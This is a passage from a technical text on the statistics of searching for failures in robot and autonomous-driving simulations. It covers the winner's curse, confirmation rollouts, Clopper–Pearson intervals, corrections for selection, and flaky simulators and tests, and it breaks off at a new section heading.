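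Wald's limits account for checking the results after every rollout. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is not a safe substitute, because its 5 per cent chance of being wrong applies to one sample size chosen in advance. Checking it after every rollout, and stopping as soon as it excludes the threshold, gives many more chances for an error. The same issue arises with ERAHBO, where Che and colleagues' theorem covers repeat counts fixed before the results come in. They leave a full analysis of stopping in response to the results to future work.

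Early stopping also distorts the observed failure rate. If a scenario fails half the time, testing usually stops at its third failure, when an average of about 58 per cent of its runs have failed. The test sorts scenarios reliably, but the tester should not report the raw failure rate as an estimate of p(x).

Even with early stopping, showing that scenarios are safe takes many rollouts. In the space where 2 per cent of scenarios fail half the time, each safe scenario takes 18 rollouts, so a budget of 400 would classify about 22 scenarios. Fewer than half of such searches would include one of the failing scenarios. A surrogate that pools verdicts from neighbouring positions can reduce the number of rollouts needed.

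## Lucky failures and how to confirm them

However a tester divides the rollouts, the search ends with a list of scenarios where the policy did badly. The policy fails often in some of these scenarios, but in others it seldom fails and just happened to do so during the search. The recorded verdicts look the same in both cases.

### The winner's curse

The scenario with the worst observed result is usually less dangerous than it looks. Its result reflects both its failure probability and luck, and a tester who picks the scenario with the most extreme result tends to pick one whose runs were unlucky. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the effect is worst when many candidates are nearly tied.

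Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cube positions ten times each, and the arm has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the cube at every one of them. A given position has only a 0.16 per cent chance of five or more failures. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 reaches five is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00163)^{1000} \approx 0.80$$

The worst position in such a search has about five failures on average, so the tester would report a weak spot with a failure rate of about 50 per cent even though the table has no weak spots.

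Now suppose there are real weak spots. As in the earlier search, eight of the 400 scenarios fail half the time, but the other 392 fail 1 per cent of the time instead of never. Running each scenario once produces an average of 4 failures from the eight dangerous scenarios and 3.9 from the rest. About half the reported failures are therefore *lucky failures*, which make a scenario look far more dangerous than it is.

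Some search methods build new scenarios from earlier failures, so a lucky failure can also misdirect the rest of the search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search using only one simulator per test may evolve flaky tests.

Margins suffer from the same curse. Suppose the true mean margins of K scenarios vary with a standard deviation of s, and the search measures each with an error whose standard deviation is e. If both follow bell curves, the scenario with the lowest measured margin looks worse than it is by an average of

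$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a more general version for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best.

With 16 scenarios and both standard deviations at 1 cm, the lowest margin is about 1.25 cm too low on average. Averaging four rollouts of each scenario halves e and reduces the error to 0.4 cm. With 1,000 scenarios and one rollout of each, the error is 2.3 cm.

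Decision analysts call the same effect the *optimizer's curse*. In an example that *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, but the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.85 standard deviations. The exaggeration shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. This still holds in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error in their figures for options that differ in value.

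### Five fresh rollouts

The simplest remedy is to run each selected scenario again with new seeds. These *confirmation rollouts* are separate from the ones used to select the scenario.

Suppose the tester gives each failed scenario in the second example five confirmation rollouts and keeps it only if at least two fail. A scenario with failure probability p has this chance of being kept:

$$1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

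| Failures required in five rollouts | Dangerous scenarios kept (p = 50%) | Others kept (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.001% |

The search produces about eight failed scenarios, so confirming them takes about 40 rollouts, a tenth as many as the search used. Requiring two failures leaves an average of 3.25 dangerous scenarios and 0.004 others. Confirmation can't recover the roughly four dangerous scenarios that passed their only run.

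The rule works so well here because no scenario has a failure rate between 1 and 50 per cent. It would keep only 8 per cent of scenarios that fail 10 per cent of the time. To separate these from scenarios that fail 1 per cent of the time, the tester could run 30 confirmation rollouts and still require at least two failures. That would keep 82 per cent of the scenarios with a 10 per cent failure rate and 3.6 per cent of those with a 1 per cent failure rate.

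### Exact intervals for small counts

A tester who reports a failure rate should also report its uncertainty. The textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), is unreliable for small counts. For one failure in one run, it gives 100 per cent, plus or minus zero.

The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval avoids this by including only the failure probabilities p that are compatible with the observed count. Its lower end is the p that gives a 2.5 per cent chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and its upper end is the p that gives the same chance of a count no higher than that. For one failure in ten runs, the lower end solves 1 − (1−p)¹⁰ = 0.025.

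| Failures | Runs | 95% exact interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 30.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 14.7% to 94.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 39.8% to 60.2% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned policies, uses this interval because it contains the true failure probability at least 95 per cent of the time, for any failure probability and any number of runs. The guarantee requires the runs to be independent. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is often narrower but lacks this guarantee. For one success in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 2 to 40 per cent.

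Five rollouts are enough to sort scenarios when the dangerous ones fail half the time, but too few to estimate p(x) precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated manipulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks. With 100 episodes, the confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points when the failure rate is near 50 per cent.

### Why search results cannot serve as confirmation

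These intervals assume that the tester chose the scenario before seeing its results. In the search of 1,000 identical positions, the worst one almost always has at least four failures in ten runs. The exact 95 per cent interval for four failures in ten starts at 12 per cent, so the interval for the worst position almost always excludes the true failure rate of 10 per cent. In the search of 400 scenarios, every reported failure gets an interval of 2.5 to 100 per cent, which is wrong for all the lucky failures.

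Adding the search result to the confirmation results brings back part of the bias. A scenario that fails 1 per cent of the time would average a measured failure rate of 17.5 per cent over the six runs, because the search run is always a failure. If the search failure also counted towards the two required, the tester would keep 4.9 per cent of the lucky scenarios instead of 0.1 per cent.

*Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), which tunes the design of clinical trials, gives similar advice. It chooses the setting with the best mean under the surrogate model rather than the one with the best single outcome, then recommends an independent run to estimate that setting's performance.

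Fresh runs can change which search method looks better. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, for designing the rewards that train agents. On three seeds per task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random finalists scored higher, leaving random search ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. The winner's curse can explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random search scores rose. The fresh seeds may have suited the random candidates better.

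If the tester uses confirmation results to decide what to report, those results also become selection data and overstate the failure rate. Scenarios that fail half the time and pass the two-in-five rule have an average confirmation failure rate of 58 per cent. The tester can avoid this bias by publishing every confirmation result, including those of rejected scenarios, or by running another batch on the scenarios that remain.

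Fresh data removes the bias on average, but each estimate is still noisy. In Hu and Tang's work with language models, when the loops selected on 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

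### How a surrogate shrinks extreme results

A surrogate gives some protection even before confirmation, because it pulls extreme results towards what it expects. Suppose mean margins across the table have an average of m₀ and a variance of τ, and a single rollout has noise variance σ². After one rollout with margin y, and with no neighbouring runs, the estimated mean margin is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau}\, m_0 + \frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau}\, y$$

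If m₀ is 3 cm, τ is 1 cm² and σ² is 4 cm², a margin of −1 cm gives an estimate of +2.2 cm, because the surrogate treats most of the bad result as noise.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the same kind of formula to online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the changes that tested best. They prove that the estimates need no further correction for selection if the true effects come from the distribution the model assumes. In the example with 400 scenarios, a model given the correct proportions would assign each failed scenario a failure probability of 26 per cent. This is the average for those scenarios, but none of them fails 26 per cent of the time, so the tester still needs confirmation rollouts to tell them apart.

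If the assumptions are wrong, the surrogate may shrink too little. With σ² set at 0.25 instead of 4, the same rollout gives an estimated mean margin of −0.2 cm. A surrogate with constant noise shrinks too little where outcomes vary most, which is also where extreme results are most common.

Shrinking too much can hide a real weak spot, so Mudd and colleagues shrink very extreme results less than moderate ones. In a failure search, this would help preserve an isolated weak spot, but it would also preserve a result that was unusually bad only by chance.

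A surrogate can also be wrong about scenarios that nobody has run. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft-wing design, notes that its surrogate's errors vary most away from the data, where the search tends to go. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), good accuracy or calibration does not rule out spurious gains when the same model is used to choose an option and to evaluate it. A predicted weak spot therefore needs fresh rollouts as much as an observed one.

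### Allowing for many candidates

When fresh rollouts are impractical, the tester can widen the intervals to allow for selection. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all the candidates. With 1,000 positions, each gets a 99.995 per cent interval. For five failures in ten runs, that interval is about 4 to 96 per cent, which includes the true 10 per cent but is so wide that it is almost useless.

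After confirmation, any correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover the scenarios that were retested. If eight were retested and one failed four of its five fresh rollouts, the lower end of the interval for its failure rate is 28 per cent without a correction and 16 per cent with one. The tester needs the correction if they single out the worst of the eight or want all eight intervals to be right at once.

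The *zoom correction* of Zrnic and Fithian allows mainly for candidates that could plausibly have come out worst. For any proposed set of true mean margins, let Δⱼ be how far scenario j lies above the lowest. The method puts an interval around each proposed mean, with half-width

$$\max\left(r,\; \frac{\Delta_j}{2}\right)$$

It then makes r as small as possible while keeping the chance that any measurement falls outside its interval at 5 per cent or less. Scenarios far from the worst have such wide intervals that they add almost nothing to that chance. The confidence interval for the selected scenario contains every value that scenario takes in the proposed sets that fit the measurements.

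The tester doesn't have to try every set. If nothing is known about how the measurement errors are related, the half-width on the side that guards against exaggeration solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} S\!\left(\max\left\{r,\; \frac{\hat\Delta_j - r}{3}\right\}\right) = 0.05$$

where Δ̂ⱼ is the measured gap and S(r) is the chance that one measurement is off by more than r. A scenario counts in full if its gap is at most 4r. On the other side the limit is 2r, so that side of the interval can be shorter.

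Suppose the tester runs each of 100 scenarios 25 times, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so each average has a standard error of 0.2 cm. The scenario with the lowest average has four others within 1 cm of it, and the remaining 95 are at least 4 cm above it.

| Method | Interval for the lowest mean margin |
|---|---|
| No correction | ±0.39 cm |
| Zoom correction | ±0.52 cm |
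| Bonferroni | ±0.70 cm |

The zoom correction here is almost the same as a Bonferroni correction for five scenarios. It can also be used to list the scenarios whose true mean margin might be the lowest, which here are the same five. Another version covers the k worst scenarios at once.

With 1,000 nearly tied positions, the zoom correction has no advantage over Bonferroni. It also requires a valid bound on each measurement's error, which the usual formulas don't provide if the search uses a scenario's results to decide when to stop repeating it. Zrnic and Fithian say that a *hybrid* method is typically more powerful when the errors are normally distributed with known correlations.

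The right correction also depends on whether the quantity of interest is the selected scenario's true failure rate, the worst scenario's true failure rate, or the difference between them, called the *regret*. Suppose the selected scenario appears to fail 60 per cent of the time but really fails 30 per cent of the time, while the worst scenario really fails 50 per cent of the time. The estimate is 30 points too high for the selected scenario but only 10 points too high for the worst one, and the regret is 20 points. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested corrections for randomised experiments and found that none was best for all three quantities.

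Retesting several leading scenarios, instead of only the first, can reduce the regret. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) replayed searches by language-model agents and used the last round for retests. For one model, retesting the top three candidates recovered about 23 per cent of the loss from picking the wrong candidate. Retesting did not help another model, whose leading candidates already had repeat measurements.

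### Failures that repeat for the wrong reason

A failure that recurs in confirmation rollouts may still be caused by the simulator rather than the policy. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five simulated tasks in which a robot places objects in thin-walled containers. One policy failed 44 times, and in 40 of those runs an object shot away after a contact that neither the robot nor gravity could explain. In one case, a can already in the basket sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in a single physics step.

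By replaying runs exactly and then changing one physics setting, Zhou and colleagues found that the physics engine was detecting overlaps between objects that were not touching. After the faulty collision-detection threshold was corrected, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. New rollouts on the uncorrected simulator would have confirmed many of these failures, so a tester should also inspect what happened in each failure.

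Engineers may then want a simpler version of the failing test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) presents a method that removes parts of a test and reruns it several times to check that the same kind of failure remains. For a lift-dispatching system and a small rover, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A shortened test helps with debugging, but it is a new scenario, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the original's.

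### Flaky simulators and comparisons of search algorithms

Lucky failures can also distort comparisons between search methods. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using five combinations of simulator and driving system. Three used the CARLA driving simulator, each with a different driver: CARLA's built-in one, Pylot (several neural networks and a conventional controller), or Transfuser (a single network). The other two used the BeamNG driving simulator with its built-in driver, one in town traffic and the other alone on a single-lane road.

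They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each setup, or 100 for the slower Transfuser, and ran each one ten times. They fixed the seeds they could control and ran both simulators in synchronous mode. The table shows, for each requirement, the percentage of scenarios that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others.

| Setup | Stay in lane | Avoid other vehicles | Avoid static objects | Reach destination |
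|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, traffic | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, single lane | 0.9 | – | – | – |

The two BeamNG setups used the same simulator and driver, so the difference in lane-keeping, 66.9 per cent against 0.9, probably comes from the scenarios and how each setup scores lane-keeping. Amini and colleagues ran the neural networks alone and found no randomness in them. They suspect that the randomness comes from the simulators, image noise and message timing, but they did not isolate the causes.

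Two of the researchers watched all ten runs of 40 flaky scenarios to see whether simulator glitches explained the flaky results. Only one scenario included something physically impossible, a road that disappeared under the car. The others involved unstable driving or ordinary differences between runs, such as hitting another vehicle in some but not others. Discarding flaky scenarios as glitches would therefore remove many that deserve investigation.

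Amini and colleagues then compared two random search methods, one that ran each scenario once and one that ran it ten times and kept the worst result. Each search tried 50 scenarios, and they repeated it 20 times, for 1,000 scenarios for each method. The table gives the number of scenarios that failed in the one-run search, then the number in the ten-run search.

| Setup | Stay in lane | Avoid other vehicles | Avoid static objects | Reach destination |
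|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 203 → 611 | 0 → 645 | 122 → 888 | 225 → 489 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0 → 12 | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| BeamNG, traffic | 240 → 669 | 712 → 744 | 325 → 328 | 129 → 227 |

The ten-run search also found significantly lower worst margins in every case. But it used ten times as many simulations, and keeping the worst of ten results introduces the winner's curse. In the example with 400 scenarios, running each one ten times and counting it as failed if any run failed would produce about 45 failed scenarios instead of eight, and 82 per cent of them would be lucky failures. A fairer test would give the one-run search ten times as many scenarios and compare the two lists of failures after confirmation.

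Some of these counts also conflict with the flakiness rates. With CARLA's built-in driver, 645 scenarios broke the rule on other vehicles at least once in ten runs, but only 66 of 1,000 were flaky on that rule. The other 579 or so should have failed every time, yet the one-run search found none. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same kind of scenario under the same threshold, so the size of the effect in this setup is uncertain.

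Amini and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate earlier comparisons of search methods, because those studies usually repeated whole searches and compared them statistically. They warn, however, that flakiness may affect absolute figures, such as the number of failures found. Their view of the earlier comparisons is reasonable if every method runs each scenario equally often. If one method repeats scenarios and counts a scenario as a failure when any run fails, its total will be higher even if it is no better at finding dangerous scenarios.

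### A classifier that saves reruns

Running every scenario ten times takes a lot of computation, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which scenarios need it. They counted a scenario as flaky if any of its scores varied by more than 5 per cent of the largest variation seen for that score. One classifier used the scenario's settings and the scores from a single run. In the three setups they tested, it identified 76 to 93 per cent of the flaky scenarios, and 89 to 100 per cent of those it flagged were flaky. The result is less impressive for BeamNG because at least 68 per cent of the scenarios there were flaky.

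In a search, this classifier decides after the first run whether to repeat the scenario. After each repeat, another classifier uses the spread of results so far to decide whether to continue, up to ten runs. Amini and colleagues compared this with a rule that always runs a scenario twice and continues only if the results differ by more than a threshold.

| Setup | Ten runs each | Simple rule | Classifiers |
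|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
| BeamNG, traffic | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

The classifiers found lower worst margins than the simple rule in eight of 12 comparisons and higher ones in four. Both methods did better than using one run per scenario but worse than using ten. The classifiers learned from the 10,000 runs already collected for each setup, and Amini and colleagues expect that they may not work with another simulator or driving system. The classifiers therefore save runs only in later tests of the same setup.

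The classifiers predict whether a scenario's results will vary, not how often it will fail. They can help a tester choose which scenarios to rerun, but the tester still has to count failures in fresh rollouts.

### What a report should state

*Physical AI* cites a review that found robot studies often don't adequately report trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and uncertainty. For a failure found by search, readers also need to know how the tester selected it. An entry for one cube position might contain the following.

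| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1 in the search, 5 in confirmation |
| Failures | 1 in the search, 3 in confirmation |
| Interval | 15 to 95 per cent (95 per cent exact interval, confirmation rollouts only) |
| Selection method | One of 8 failures among 400 random positions, each run once; all 8 retested |
| Seeds | New policy and simulator seeds for every rollout, with the values listed |

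The report should list the search and confirmation counts on separate lines because only the confirmation count gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. It should also give the number of candidates, because one failure among 400 scenarios is much weaker evidence than one failure in a scenario the tester chose in advance. If the tester retested only some of the failures, the report should give the number retested and the reason.

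The report should also name the formula for the interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that *AutoEval* doesn't give the formula for its intervals. If several rollouts shared a session or a human operator, the tester should say so, because the exact interval assumes the rollouts are independent.

Listing a run's seed does not guarantee that the run can be replayed. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tests robots controlled by generated code, and a seeding limitation allowed some of its retries to start from different layouts. A tester should therefore report whether a replay with the same seed gave the same result. Amini and colleagues likewise recommend measuring and reporting how much randomness the simulator adds.

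The number of rollouts can be misleading when a claim is about a type of object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the tester tried. Fifty rollouts with one greasy cube would measure how often the arm drops that cube, but would be poor evidence about greasy cubes in general.

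## Whether a rarely repeated failure counts as a finding

Some failures don't recur in any of the confirmation rollouts, and the tester has to decide whether to keep them. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The simulated car drives around a stationary vehicle and approaches another car waiting at a red light. On most runs it stops well behind the waiting car, but on others it pulls up alongside, turns left from a straight-only lane and hits the waiting car. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs of the same scenario.

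A tester who saw the crash once and then got five clean reruns might argue for discarding it because such a rare failure matters little. The tester might also argue that a crash that doesn't come back was probably a simulator fault. Huai and colleagues cite earlier work on self-driving cars that discarded such results.

### Five clean reruns

Suppose the car's failure probability is 0.2, as 4 crashes in 20 runs suggest. The chance that five reruns all pass is

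$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

so about one tester in three would see no second crash. It would take 14 reruns to bring that chance below 5 per cent, or 299 if the failure probability were 1 per cent. By the exact interval, five passes are compatible with any failure probability up to 52 per cent, so they can't show that a failure is rare.

The failure probability of 0.2 is uncertain. Huai and colleagues also write that the failure appeared only once after 18 reruns of this scenario. If the probability were 0.2, 18 runs would contain at most one failure about 10 per cent of the time, so the true probability may be lower. Five reruns without a failure would then be even more likely.

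Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and doesn't let it block the new version (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*). If a robot failed a scenario 80 per cent of the time, this rule would dismiss the failure about two times in three. The rule makes more sense for a browser, where the same code should normally give the same result, than for a policy that chooses its actions partly at random.

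A rerun that passes may also have been a near miss. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that driving simulations without a failure contain many near-failures, and that tiny changes to the simulation at those moments often cause a real failure. The tester should therefore check how close each rerun came to failing, since five passes with 2 metres to spare are more reassuring than five with 2 centimetres.

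### Rare failures in common situations

A failure probability describes a single encounter with a scenario, so the number of failures in a year also depends on how often the robot encounters it.

| Failure probability | Encounters per year | Failures per year | Chance that five reruns all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 33% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 95% |

In this example, the scenario that causes the most failures is the one that a tester is most likely to discard.

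Encounters are hard to count because no robot meets exactly the same scenario twice. The tester has to estimate how often similar situations arise and assume that the failure probability is about the same in all of them. A new product may have no usage data, so nobody can tell whether a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs matters.

Some failures are too rare to worry about. If a robot fails 1 per cent of the time in a situation it meets ten times a year, it will fail there about once a decade. The tester can reasonably ignore this if the result is a dropped cube, but not if it is a collision with a pedestrian.

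### Blaming the simulator

Simulators have faults. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) examines 885 bugs in the software of AI-controlled robots and attributes 230 of them to simulation, more than to perception, interaction or control. The study counts bugs rather than failed test runs, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular crash is spurious.

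If a failure doesn't recur on reruns, that is evidence of a simulator fault only if such faults recur less often than the policy's own failures. But simulator faults can recur, as the faulty collision-detection threshold in the previous section did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults in simulated networks and drones, such as movement updates applied twice per step, and warns that a learning agent may find a bug before a person does. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) describes failures caused by unrealistic contact, friction and materials. These errors are part of the simulator's model of the world, so they can affect every run, whereas a real failure of the policy may happen in only one run in five.

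The randomness can also come from the policy. One of the systems that Valle and colleagues study assigns lifts to passengers using a genetic algorithm, which searches for good assignments partly at random. The building simulator is deterministic, so any variation between runs, including a failure that doesn't recur, comes from the software under test.

Even when the simulator does cause the variation, the failure may be informative. Apollo's planning software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but message timing affects which input it receives. A real car's computer has message delays too. The crash at the red light suggests that a small change in timing can lead to a dangerous plan, which is worth knowing even if the simulator's delays are unrealistic. However, the 20 per cent figure wouldn't apply to a real car, because the failure probability depends on how the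 delays vary.

### What discarding saves

The best reason to discard these failures is the effort of investigating them. An engineer may need many reruns to see the failure again, and may then find nothing wrong with the policy. Haben and colleagues point out that false alarms also make developers trust the tests less, so they may start to ignore real faults.

Most failures that don't recur may be unimportant. Suppose 8 of 400 scenarios are dangerous and fail 20 per cent of the time, while the rest fail 1 per cent of the time. Running each scenario once produces about 5.5 failures on average. If the tester reruns each failed scenario five times, about 4.3 of them pass every rerun, and only 0.5 of those are dangerous. Discarding all 4.3 would be right about seven times out of eight, but it would also lose about a third of the dangerous scenarios that the search had found.

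More reruns would take less effort than an investigation. Twenty more for each of the 4.3 scenarios would take about 85 rollouts. Keeping only the scenarios where the policy fails at least twice in those reruns would retain 93 per cent of the dangerous scenarios and 1.7 per cent of the others. If that is too many rollouts, the tester can postpone debugging and record the failure with its rerun counts. The failure still shows that the policy can fail in that scenario, unless the simulator was at fault.

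An automatic filter can identify flaky tests accurately and still discard most of the failures that reveal real faults. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds and trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from the words in their code. When the best classifier labelled a test flaky, it was right 99.2 per cent of the time, yet it would have dismissed 76.2 per cent of the failures that revealed real faults. Tests that had been flaky at some other time revealed more than a third of the faults. This suggests that a robot scenario's next failure is worth investigating even if its earlier results were flaky.

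The study probably understates the problem because it counts a failure as a real fault only if every rerun failed. A fault that makes a test fail half the time would usually count as flakiness.

### Replaying the planner's inputs

Huai and colleagues developed DeFT to let engineers replay a failure that reruns may not reproduce. Apollo has separate modules that locate the car, detect and predict traffic, plan a path and steer along it. The modules run at their own pace and exchange messages. DeFT records the messages during an ordinary simulation, then works out which ones the planning module used:

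1. For each planned path, it lists the messages sent before that path appeared.
2. It guesses when the planner took its inputs and picks one message of each type from before that moment. It favours recent messages and never picks one older than the planner had already used.
3. It runs the planner alone on these inputs and compares the new path with the original, point by point. If the two are close enough, the inputs become a test.

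The test reproduces the failure if the planner again chooses the path that led to the collision. Saving the inputs inside the planner would be simpler, but Huai and colleagues found that this slowed each planning step by about 50 milliseconds, or 23 per cent. In a timing-sensitive system, such a delay could change the outcome.

Of 6,158 generated scenarios, 658 ended in a collision on the first run. Each scenario was then rerun nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and 471 recurred in all nine. DeFT reproduced the faulty path for all 658 every time.

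Huai and colleagues describe 187 of the 6,158 scenarios, or 3 per cent, as having unstable outcomes. Of the 658 first-run collisions, 471 recurred every time and 187 did not. Because the two counts match, the figure for unstable outcomes seems to leave out scenarios that passed at first and crashed later. The 187 scenarios are 28 per cent of the first-run collisions.

Most of these 187 failures were probably not rare. Besides the 471 failures that always recurred, each round of reruns reproduced between 93 and 127 of the 187, or 50 to 68 per cent. A rule that required a failure in every rerun would have discarded all 187, even though they recurred more than half the time on average.

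DeFT provides good evidence about the cause of a failure. If the planner, replayed on its own, chooses a path into another car, then it is at least partly responsible and the crash wasn't just a glitch in the simulated physics. The simulator may still have contributed by supplying unrealistic inputs. For a diffusion or flow policy, a similar replay would also need the random numbers used to generate each action.

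However, a replay gives no information about p(x), because it repeats one draw of Z, as a rerun with a fixed seed does. A failure that happens once in a million runs will recur in every replay, just like one that happens half the time.

The same limit applies after a repair. The replay shows whether the planner still chooses the old path from the old inputs, but the new path might also end in a collision. If the repair reduced the failure probability from 20 to 5 per cent, the tester would need about 75 fresh runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

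### Agreement between simulators

Another way to rule out a simulator fault is to run the scenario in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, a method that does this during the search. It runs each candidate road in two simulators and looks for roads where the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both. It also favours roads on which the simulators' results agree and roads unlike those it has already tried.

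The experiments used three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, and three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A failure found in two of the simulators counted as valid only if it recurred in all five reruns on the third. On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and merges the results, and 47 per cent for searches with one simulator.

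The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because failures from a single simulator had to recur on both of the others. If each extra simulator independently confirmed 70 per cent of failures, 49 per cent would pass both checks, close to the 47 per cent observed. The results also depended on the network. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of the failures it found were valid for one network and about 25 per cent for another.

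When several simulators agree on a failure, a fault in only one of them is unlikely to be the cause. They can still share an error, since Udacity and Donkey, for example, are both built on the Unity game engine. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, so it could fail on a road they could handle even if every simulator was working correctly.

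MultiSim can also use a classifier to predict which roads the simulators will disagree on, and skip them. On a map of the roads by curvature and number of turns, the predicted disagreements lay between the regions where the car failed and those where it passed. Flaky scenarios are also likely to lie there, so skipping these roads is risky when searching for high failure probabilities.

Agreement between simulators doesn't measure p(x) either, because each simulator has its own physics and timing, and so its own failure probability for a given road. Requiring five failures in five reruns also selects for failures that happen nearly every time. A road on which the policy fails 20 per cent of the time in the third simulator would pass this check only 0.03 per cent of the time.

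### Shortening a flaky test

Valle and colleagues run a failing test repeatedly before shortening it by delta debugging. Because the same test can fail in different ways, they group its failures by similarity and keep only the most common group, which they assume is the most critical. This also discards rare failures, although a rare collision could matter more than a common minor fault.

The program then removes everything after the failure and the first half of what remains, so that the test starts closer to the failure. For example, a small rover that drives round a track would start further along, in the position and direction it had at that point. The program runs the shortened test 30 times, then uses one statistical test to check whether the failure still happens about as often and another to check whether the failures still look alike. If both hold, the program shortens the test again.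 Otherwise, it restores some of what it removed.

A faster version runs each shortened test only once at first. It accepts the cut if the result is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average for the earlier failures, and does the 30 runs only for doubtful cases and the final answer.

Valle and colleagues applied both versions ten times to each of six days of lift traffic (3,105 to 6,558 passengers a day) and each of three rover tracks. In three of the lift tests, both versions produced shortened tests that failed on every run. With the faster version, the median failure rate was 100 per cent on two rover tracks and above 80 per cent on the third. Valle and colleagues think the shortened tests fail more often than the originals because they have fewer steps in which random differences can build up.

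The starting point offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the car at the red light pulls up alongside the waiting car on one run in five and always crashes from there. A test that starts with the two cars side by side would fail every time, while the full scenario fails 20 per cent of the time. If every failure passes through the same dangerous state, then

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{reach the state}) \times \Pr(\text{fail from the state})$$

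The shortened test shows where the run becomes dangerous, but it measures only the second factor. The tester needs full runs to learn how often the policy reaches that point.

The method also needs a failure that recurs often enough to study. If a policy fails in a scenario one time in 20, about a fifth of 30-run batches will contain no failures.

Once the tester has identified the dangerous state, measuring separately how often runs reach it and how often they then fail can give a more precise estimate of a rare failure's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of full runs reach the state and 5 per cent of runs from there fail, so that p(x) is 1 per cent. With 200 full runs, the standard error would be about 70 per cent of the true value. With 100 full runs and 100 shortened runs that start from the dangerous state, it would be about 50 per cent, and the shortened runs take less time. This works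 only if the shortened runs start from a representative sample of the states that full runs reach. A single starting point copied from one failed run may be more dangerous than the rest.

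## How robot tests have handled varying outcomes

Most of the recent studies compared here run each scenario once, although testers could repeat scenarios, model the noise and confirm each failure with fresh rollouts. Some of the studies' conclusions hold however much outcomes vary, but others hold only if a second run would have ended the same way.

### 2,331 trials on a real arm

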